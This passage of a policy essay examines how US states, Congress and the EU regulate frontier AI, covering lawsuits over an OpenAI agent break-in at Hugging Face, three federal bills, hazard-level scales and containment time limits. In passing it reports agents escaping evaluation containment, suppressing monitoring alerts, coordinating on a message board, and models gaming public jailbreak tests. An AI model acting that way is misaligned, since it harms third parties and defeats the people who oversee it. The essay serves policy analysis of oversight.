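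Days before the letter, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had called for the government to have the power to block dangerous models, based on outside assessment and with protection against political favouritism. Mayer Brown suggests a more modest improvement, that the department use an existing category of the export control list to publish the technical characteristics that concern it. The Congressional Research Service advises Congress to consider how such compulsory measures affect companies' willingness to cooperate with the voluntary process.

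### How the lawsuits change what companies say

In the Codex dispute, a precise promise proved riskier for OpenAI than a vague one would have been. OpenAI's text tied a named risk level to a named kind of safeguard, which allowed the Midas Project to accuse the company of a breach.

Companies also take a legal risk when they are candid. The fifteen attorneys general drew much of their letter from OpenAI's own account of the break-in, which it had published less than two weeks earlier. According to Boone, Bonta's complaint also cites the company's October disclosure that agents inside it could suppress monitoring alerts, and its November research on why more capable models are harder to supervise. Such findings are valuable to every other laboratory, but the next company to make one will know that it could be cited in a lawsuit.

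The advocacy groups go further and use executives' years of public warnings as evidence. They quote Altman's 2015 remark that AI will probably "lead to the end of the world" and Amodei's estimate of a 25% chance that things go "really, really badly".

However, a developer can be sued for omitting a risk as well as for describing one. In his complaint, Bonta criticizes OpenAI both for being too secretive and for what it disclosed. A deception claim would be much stronger if a company hid an incident that later became public. Companies that sell shares to the public must also describe their main risks to investors. In its stock-market filing of 10 November, Anthropic warned that the entire insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophic AI incident, and the advocacy groups quoted the warning two days later.

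These pressures probably affect informal cooperation more than formal reports. According to Duball, OpenAI fired three safety employees for allegedly sharing confidential information with outside evaluators, and one of them had been its contact with METR and Redwood during the reviews of the Hugging Face incident. OpenAI said they had mishandled sensitive information and violated its policies. Even if they did violate the policies, other employees will probably be more careful about what they tell evaluators.

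General law also has a large advantage over any list of technical requirements, because it covers conduct that nobody thought to prohibit. When California wrote SB 53, few legislators were worried about a thousand agents sharing notes on an improvised message board, but the Unfair Competition Law can apply to such conduct without mentioning it. That law also has no computing threshold, so it can reach less advanced models.

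Enforcement without a technical standard is slow and uncertain. Bonta filed the suit four months after the break-in, and a final judgment could take years. By then, OpenAI will have replaced the models involved several times. Until there is a judgment, other developers can only guess how much containment is enough. If OpenAI settles, they may never find out, because settlements usually leave open whether the defendant broke the law.

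### Federal attempts to override state AI laws

Congress could take much of this enforcement away from the states by passing a federal law that overrides theirs, which is called pre-emption. It has tried several times without success. In May 2025 House leaders proposed a ten-year ban on enforcing state AI laws, but Congress dropped the proposal in July. That November, 36 attorneys general opposed a similar provision in the annual defence bill, according to the California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Opposes FCC’s Inquiry into State AI Preemption* (2025).

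In September 2025 the Federal Communications Commission, which regulates telephone and broadcast services, asked whether state AI laws might "effectively" prohibit companies from providing telecommunications. A 1996 act forbids states to do that. Bonta and 23 other attorneys general answered that the commission has no authority over information services such as AI. Their argument looks especially strong for frontier laws, because a duty to publish a safety framework doesn't stop anyone from running a telephone network.

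In December 2025 Trump signed an executive order directing the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. An executive order can't cancel a state law by itself, so the task force would have to persuade judges that a particular law conflicts with the Constitution or a federal statute. As of early December 2026, no court appears to have blocked SB 53, and Congress hasn't passed a law that overrides it.

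Developers have changed their position. OpenAI now promotes what it calls "reverse federalism", in which states adopt compatible protections that eventually become a national standard. Calvin thought this sounded "kinda like normal federalism", according to The Next Web. The same article cites Miles Brundage, a former head of policy research at OpenAI, who pointed out in August that some of the companies asking for regulation had been trying to overturn most state AI laws less than a year earlier.

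The effect of any future federal law on cases like Bonta's would depend heavily on its wording. A ban on state laws that specifically regulate AI would threaten SB 53 and its counterparts in New York and Illinois, but it might leave alone consumer-protection and nuisance law, which apply to every business. In that case, states would lose the frameworks and incident reports and keep only the power to sue after something had gone wrong.

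## What uniform standards are proposed, and would they work?

By early December 2026, members of Congress had put forward three serious proposals for regulating frontier models. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, find that all three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department to set up a system for evaluating advanced models, let the government block dangerous ones, and leave stronger state laws in force. None of the three has passed, and none appears to contain a score that a model must reach. They differ mainly in who would choose such a score and whether anyone would be required to choose one.

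### Three bills in Congress

The FRONTIER Act would require the least of developers. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the first version in July. Trahan has since revised it, and Obernolte hasn't formally signed on to the new version.

The July text uses the same main numbers as the state laws. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Congresswoman Lori Trahan's office gives the same computing threshold, and the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* defines catastrophic risk by the same casualty and damage figures. Coverage also depends on a developer's spending on AI research, which *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act*, from Congressman Jay Obernolte's office, presents as a way to spare smaller companies. According to Trahan's statement on Capitol Releases, the largest developers would publish safety frameworks,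 submit to outside audits and report incidents to a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security.

Private "independent verification organisations", licensed by the government, would do the checking. In the *Trahan Obernolte AI Framework FAQ* (Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan, 2026), written for a June draft, the sponsors justified this by saying that private bodies are "inherently more agile than a federal regulator". Agility is a plausible reason to let them invent tests, but a weaker reason to let them set pass marks, because two verifiers could choose different marks and a developer could hire the more lenient verifier. The revised bill has no binding federal safety standards that would prevent this.

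*Congress moves at tech pace*, an online analysis of the July text, calls it "a visibility bill at heart", with an emergency power attached. *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office* points out that this power would let the Commerce Secretary suspend or restrict a model even inside the company that made it. An emergency order without a published criterion would raise the same doubts as the letter that took Anthropic's models offline in June.

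Senator Adam Schiff, a California Democrat, introduced the MONITOR Act on 3 December, according to Targeted News Service. The bill would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model. Hashim and colleagues think it would in effect formalise what the Trump administration already does. Like the FRONTIER Act, the bill relies on private verifiers.

Under an approval system, the regulator must decide what is good enough, but it doesn't have to apply the same number to every product. Before a major drug trial in the United States, for example, the company and the Food and Drug Administration normally agree on which outcome the trial will measure and how to analyse it. This gives each drug a clear test to pass, though the test varies from drug to drug. The same approach could work for frontier models. It would stop a developer from explaining its criteria only after seeing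 the results, but it wouldn't make two companies' models comparable.

The SAFE AI Act is the strongest of the three. Democratic Representatives Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer and Republican Representative Celeste Maloy have released it as a discussion draft. Government evaluators would work inside AI companies and test models before internal use or release. Models would have to meet government safety standards. Companies would face civil penalties for violations, according to *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, 2026).

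The draft would also make developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against others. In the Hugging Face case, this liability might have mattered more than the testing. The break-in happened during an evaluation, so a check before deployment could have come too late unless the standards also covered the test environment. Depending on how Congress worded it, the liability rule could have let Hugging Face claim for its losses without proving that OpenAI was careless.

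The biggest problem with the draft is its timetable. The Commerce Secretary could issue emergency orders almost immediately, but most of the other measures would start after 18 months. If Congress passed the bill in spring 2027, developers wouldn't have to meet its standards until autumn 2028. Until then, the Secretary could stop a model without any standard to judge it by.

The SAFE AI Act is also the only one of the three with formal support from both parties. Democrats take control of Congress in January, and the Associated Press's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) describes AI safety as one of their targets. Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, has published principles that include a federal role in testing, according to Roll Call's *Sen. Maria Cantwell looks to federal testing role in AI safety framework*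 (2026). But President Trump could veto a bill, and the White House has so far preferred voluntary agreements.

### A speed limit on progress

One clause in the SAFE draft would let CAISI require companies to set and obey "bounds on the rate of growth in capabilities", or on what goes into developing a model. CAISI could also require specified levels of human oversight. Hashim and colleagues conclude that CAISI could in effect ban fully automated AI research.

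A limit on inputs would be fairly easy to enforce, because computing power is countable, but it would be leaky. In the example from Anthropic's policy, training computation and the efficiency of algorithms each triple in a year, for a ninefold improvement. Suppose that CAISI limited growth in computation to 1.5 times a year. The total would fall to

1.5 × 3 = 4.5

or half the usual improvement. But if AI researchers, human or otherwise, then found ways to make algorithms six times as efficient each year, the total would be back at nine. The limit would fail in exactly the situation that worries its supporters most, when AI speeds up AI research.

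A limit on capabilities would avoid that problem but would need a scale on which equal steps mean equal progress. No current benchmark provides one. A model that goes from solving 10% of hacking tasks to 20% doubles its score, as does one that goes from 45% to 90%, but nobody knows whether the two models have made the same amount of progress.

### Hazard levels

*A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI*, an unsigned proposal that circulated in Washington in November 2026, would give NIST, the Energy Department's national laboratories, and defence, intelligence and health agencies six months to publish a scale of AI hazard levels and a plan for implementing it. The scale would cover weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control, and each level would have its own required safeguards.

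The proposal draws on the Energy Department's categories for nuclear facilities and on biosafety levels. The Energy Department categorizes facilities largely by the amount of each radioactive material they hold, which an inspector can weigh. Biosafety levels depend more on expert judgement about how easily a pathogen spreads, how badly it harms people and whether a treatment exists. Frontier models are more like pathogens because there is no equivalent of weighing plutonium for them, although a regulator could try to build one from test scores.

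An invented scale for cyber capability might look like this:

| Level | Share of a fixed set of realistic attacks that the model completes | Containment during testing | Protection of the weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Under 10% | Ordinary company network controls | SL2 |
| 2 | 10% to 50% | Connections only to approved addresses; a halt within five minutes | SL3 |
| 3 | Over 50% | No outside connection; a halt within one minute | SL4 |

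A scale like this connects capability to the two kinds of protection, which the classified federal threshold doesn't do. Developers can also see in advance what they'll need to build. But a developer whose model scored 49%, just below a boundary, would save a lot of money by keeping it there, or by not testing thoroughly enough to find the extra 1%.

The scale would also need new levels regularly, because frontier models become steadily more capable every few months. The four biosafety levels have lasted for decades partly because viruses don't change in this way.

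The agencies would have to test their levels against real incidents. This is one of the best parts of the proposal, because it would show at what level the scale would have placed OpenAI's agents in June 2026, and whether that level's safeguards would have kept them away from Hugging Face. But only a few incidents are well documented, and the agencies could easily design a scale that would have prevented the last accident but might not prevent a different one.

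Under the proposal, federal examiners would work permanently at the companies with the most advanced models, with full access to facilities and models. The proposal compares them to the officials who oversee large banks and nuclear plants. Their authority would be limited to national security, so they couldn't interfere in content moderation or business decisions. AI for high-risk military and intelligence missions would face extra rules, including independent tests before deployment. Companies that knowingly hid serious risks or recklessly ignored warnings could face civil liability.

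### Who would do the testing?

*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, a September 2026 paper listed on the page for GovAI's *Technical Safeguards Against Extreme Misuse of AI*, argues that placing examiners inside a company allows deeper and more flexible checks of risks that depend on internal systems. In the case of the July break-in, a benchmark of OpenAI's models wouldn't have revealed that the company's staff were treating related warnings as separate problems, but an examiner who attended the right meetings might have noticed.

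Examiners who spend years at one company may also come to share its point of view. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission limits how long its resident inspectors stay at one plant, partly for this reason. An AI company could probably also offer a regulator's examiners jobs at several times their salary.

The Federation of American Scientists would use federally funded research and development centres as assessors. These organisations work for the government under long-term contracts, usually with limits on commercial work, and already employ people with security clearances. But they depend on the government for money, which leaves them more exposed to pressure from the White House than from OpenAI.

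The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) proposes another solution, a central body to accredit and fund evaluators. It objects that safety claims currently rest on evaluations by the companies themselves or by vendors they choose. A clearinghouse could keep the variety of private testers while preventing developers from picking a friendly one. Legislators may need time to assess these options. News From The States' *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (2026) describes lawmakers as still learning what evaluators do and where relying on them can go wrong.

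Whoever does the testing needs enough staff, and the law has to specify what happens when they fall behind. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) makes this point about OpenAI's federal blueprint. Under the blueprint, CAISI would have to evaluate a model before release but couldn't block it, and a developer could release the model if CAISI missed its deadline.

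Suppose developers release 40 frontier models in a year and one team can evaluate eight. CAISI would need five teams. With only two, it would evaluate 16 models, and if the law let developers release models without waiting for an evaluation, the other 24 would reach the public unchecked. If the law made developers wait, those 24 would be delayed even though they might be safe. An unwilling government could easily weaken the first version of the law by cutting CAISI's budget, and could use the same cut to stop the industry under the second.

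### The proposals against the five parts

| Part | FRONTIER Act, revised | MONITOR Act | SAFE AI Act draft | Hazard levels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Measure | Left to the evaluations | Left to the evaluations | Left to the government, which could limit growth in capabilities or inputs | Dangers from weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control |
| Test procedure | Developed under the new regulator | Developed under the new regulator | Developed by the government | Developed by federal agencies |
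| Pass mark | None binding | Whatever approval requires | Government safety standards | The safeguards required at each level |
| Verifier | Private verification organisations | Private verification organisations | Government evaluators inside companies | Resident federal examiners |
| Consequence | The government can block a dangerous model | No release without approval | Penalties, liability and blocked releases | Stronger safeguards; liability for hiding serious risks |

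The missing numbers aren't necessarily a defect. The first national car safety law, which Congress passed in 1966, didn't set a limit for head injuries either. It told the government to issue the first safety standards within about five months, based on existing ones, and left later standards to the agency. It therefore matters more whether an AI bill requires an agency to publish a pass mark by a certain date. The SAFE draft and the hazard-level proposal come closest to doing this. But unlike the car regulators, AI regulators would have to write their standards almost from scratch.

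### Europe's code of practice

The European Union has the most developed foreign system. Its AI Act sets extra requirements for general-purpose models that pose "systemic risk", and presumes that a model poses this risk if it was trained with more than 10²⁵ computing operations, a tenth of California's threshold. A company can show that it complies by following the EU's code of practice. The code isn't part of the law, but the law explicitly recognises it for this purpose, as *Simple summary of AI safety laws* explains.

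Developers define the code's measurable risk tiers by model capability and choose where each tier begins. They also set a security goal by naming the kinds of attacker their defences should stop, including outsiders who don't work for a state and their own insiders. A developer could adopt a security level such as SL3, but the code doesn't require it.

The code is much more specific about reporting serious incidents. The deadline for a first report depends on what happened:

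- two days for serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure;
- five days for a serious cybersecurity breach;
- ten days for a death;
- fifteen days for other serious harm, such as damage to someone's health or to property.

Much like the American states, Europe therefore sets numerical deadlines but leaves developers to decide how much risk is acceptable. The important difference is the five-day category. The European Commission's guidelines also count serious cybersecurity breaches "related to the model or its physical infrastructure" as serious incidents, so an event like the Hugging Face break-in might qualify even though nobody was hurt. But LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We’re Lucky* stresses that neither the guidelines nor the code is binding. They still matter because the Commission is the only enforcer of these rules and has explained how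 it intends to interpret them.

OpenAI and others have signed Europe's code, so supporters of an American standard can cite it as evidence that large developers will accept detailed common rules. Europe hasn't set a uniform pass mark, so the code isn't evidence that one works.

### The case for a number

Models from different companies can already be compared on the same safety test. The AI security company Gray Swan runs the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which puts 54 models through the same jailbreak tests and publishes the chance that an attack succeeds in one attempt. For attacks seeking help with chemical weapons, that chance is 1.4% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and 5.7% for Google DeepMind's Gemini 4 Neon. The attacks come partly from public competitions, and Gray Swan keeps the test questions private.

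These figures supply a measure, a test procedure and a verifier, but a legislature would still have to choose the limit. Both models would pass at 10%, Gemini would fail at 5%, and both would fail at 1%. The data don't show which limit is right, because that depends on how much harm a successful attack would do and how much the public would lose by waiting for better safeguards. But elected officials regularly make such choices, for instance about pollution, and it isn't obvious that Google should make this one about its own product.

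A common numerical standard would also change developers' incentives in a race. Suppose better containment costs a developer $50 million and saves it $100 million in expected losses from accidents. If its main rival doesn't do the same work, the developer also loses $500 million in sales because of the delay. Acting alone, it would give up $550 million to save $100 million, so it doesn't do the work. If a rule makes both companies do it, neither loses sales to the other and each is $50 million better off. Anthropic makes a version of this argument in its policy when it declines to meet some of its recommendations for the industry alone.

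In a September letter to the Senate, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) and a coalition that includes Consumer Reports, Common Cause and the Institute for Family Studies asked that government, "not AI companies", set binding standards. They also said Congress should leave states free to go further. According to Hashim and colleagues, OpenAI's leaders, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, have also called for standards that keep people in control of AI.

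A published limit for containment would also help companies. A developer that met it would know in advance that it had done what the law required, and could point to that if a prosecutor singled it out. A regulator could also act on a failed test before anyone was hurt, whereas a lawsuit usually comes after the damage.

The main alternative is a duty of care. In September, senators were discussing whether to let the Commerce Secretary ask developers to prove they were taking reasonable steps to prevent harm, according to Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026). A duty of care would cover dangers that no test anticipates, but the Secretary and eventually the courts would have to decide what "reasonable" means. California and OpenAI are in more or less that position now. The two approaches work best together, as they do for cars.

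### The case against

Cyber tests can lose much of their value within months, while rules take years. Most of the SAFE draft's measures wouldn't start for 18 months. The Institute for Security and Technology cites a law on reporting cyber incidents that Congress passed in 2022. Four years later, there was still no settled definition of an incident that companies had to report. Agencies may similarly struggle to agree on a jailbreak test in six months.

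An agency could change a number in a standard faster than Congress could, but the change may still take a year because the agency has to consult the public and survive lawsuits.

Developers would also train their models to pass the test. This can help, because a model that has learned to refuse the attacks in a test will often refuse similar ones, but some models would learn to refuse only those attacks. A regulator could detect this by keeping two sets of equally difficult attacks, one public and one secret. If 2% of the public attacks succeeded and 15% of the secret ones did, the model would have learned to refuse the public attacks without learning to refuse similar ones as reliably. The legal limit should apply to the secret set, and the regulator would have to replace that set before too many people had seen it.

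Criminals would learn little from a published pass mark for safeguards, because anyone can attack a public model and estimate how often the attacks succeed. But if the law required every developer to protect its weights to SL3 and no more, a hostile intelligence agency would learn that it could probably steal them from a company that met only the legal minimum. A government might reasonably publish a minimum and keep companies' actual levels confidential.

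The cost of compliance is a more serious objection for small developers. If testing a model costs $10 million, that is 0.1% of revenue for a company with $10 billion and 20% for one with $50 million. Obernolte and Trahan addressed this by covering only companies with large research budgets, but that leaves out a small company with a dangerous model. Hazard levels work better because they require expensive safeguards only for dangerous models. The government could also pay for the tests. Neither solution helps developers that want to publish their weights, because they can't monitor users or add safeguards afterwards. Strict requirements for dangerous models could therefore amount to a ban on releasing them openly.

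A numerical threshold can also protect a company from government intervention. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026) summarises a draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress and that Politico obtained in October. Under the bill, the government could block a model only if the model posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of doing more than $1 billion in damage, through a biological weapon, a cyberattack or loss of control. Registered evaluators, whom the developers could pay, would have 72 hours after finishing an assessment to report such a risk. The bill would also override some state laws.

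The draft's numbers are the same as California's, but they have nearly the opposite effect because they set how bad things must look before officials can act. The draft also seems to repeat the old problem of not specifying probabilities. If an evaluator puts the chance of a $20 billion attack at 5% over the next year, the expected loss is $1 billion, but a developer's lawyers could argue that a 5% risk isn't "imminent". *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* (Hashim, 2026) argues that the draft is much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and might make stopping a dangerous release legally harder than it is today.

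Anthropic calls the bill's proposals "sensible policies", and it has a fair reason to want limits on government power after the June export letter. But those limits should come with a clear duty on the developer. A high standard for stopping a model is difficult to defend when developers can release one without meeting any standard.

### Numbers that age more slowly

Some designs keep most of the advantages of a numerical standard without fixing a capability score for years. The most cautious is to test models first and choose the standard later. U.S. Congress' *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025), a bill from Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, would set up a federal testing programme to give Congress data for future rules. This was a better idea in 2025 than it is now, because developers, CAISI and private testers have since produced a lot of data. The main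 problem now is that much of it is secret or hard to compare.

A regulator could instead fix the method and let the threshold move. It might keep a few older models as reference points and run them through every new version of the test. If the model marking the boundary between two hazard levels completed 40% of the old tasks but only 25% of the new, harder ones, the boundary would move to 25%, and the level would still mean roughly the same thing. Exam boards use similar methods to compare results from different years. The reference models would need a wide range of skills, because a new test might be harder for one kind of model than for another.

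Another option is to standardise how people describe a failure. In November, the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, proposed a severity rating for jailbreaks. The rating depends on how much capability a jailbreak unlocks, how widely it works and how easy it is to use, according to *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* (Ferreira, 2026). The Forum based it on CVSS, the system that security staff use to score software flaws from 0 to 10.

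Other organisations have built rules on CVSS, though CVSS itself doesn't require anyone to fix flaws. The payment card industry, for example, generally fails a company's external security scan if the scan finds a flaw rated 4.0 or higher. A similar score for jailbreaks could have helped in the June dispute between the government and Anthropic over Fable 5. The two sides might still have disagreed about the score, but each would have had to explain which part the other had got wrong.

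The most practical numerical standards may be limits on how long a developer takes to respond when something goes wrong. A rule could set the longest permitted time between a model's first unauthorised connection and an alert, between the alert and a halt, and between the halt and a notice to the affected company. An inspector can check these times with a stopwatch and logs. The limits don't go out of date whenever a model learns a new kind of attack, or require agreement on how dangerous the model is.

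Time limits for halting agents need adjusting for scale. In 35 seconds, the time the halt at OpenAI took, 1,200 agents (roughly the number that used the message board in July) can do nearly 12 hours of combined work. A regulator might therefore set a shorter limit for larger groups of agents, or require a developer to cut the network connection first and stop the agents afterwards.

Testing detection with planted break-ins takes more work. To show with 95% confidence that a monitor catches at least 95% of such cases, it would have to catch 59 in a row, because

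0.95⁵⁹ ≈ 0.05

A company that spends billions on computing can easily afford a few dozen exercises a year. The planted cases would have to resemble what real agents do.

An agency could probably introduce limits like these within months, using practices that at least one developer already follows. These limits would have applied directly to the failures of summer 2026. But they would not stop a criminal from jailbreaking a public model or a spy from copying the weights, so they could only be the first part of a standard.
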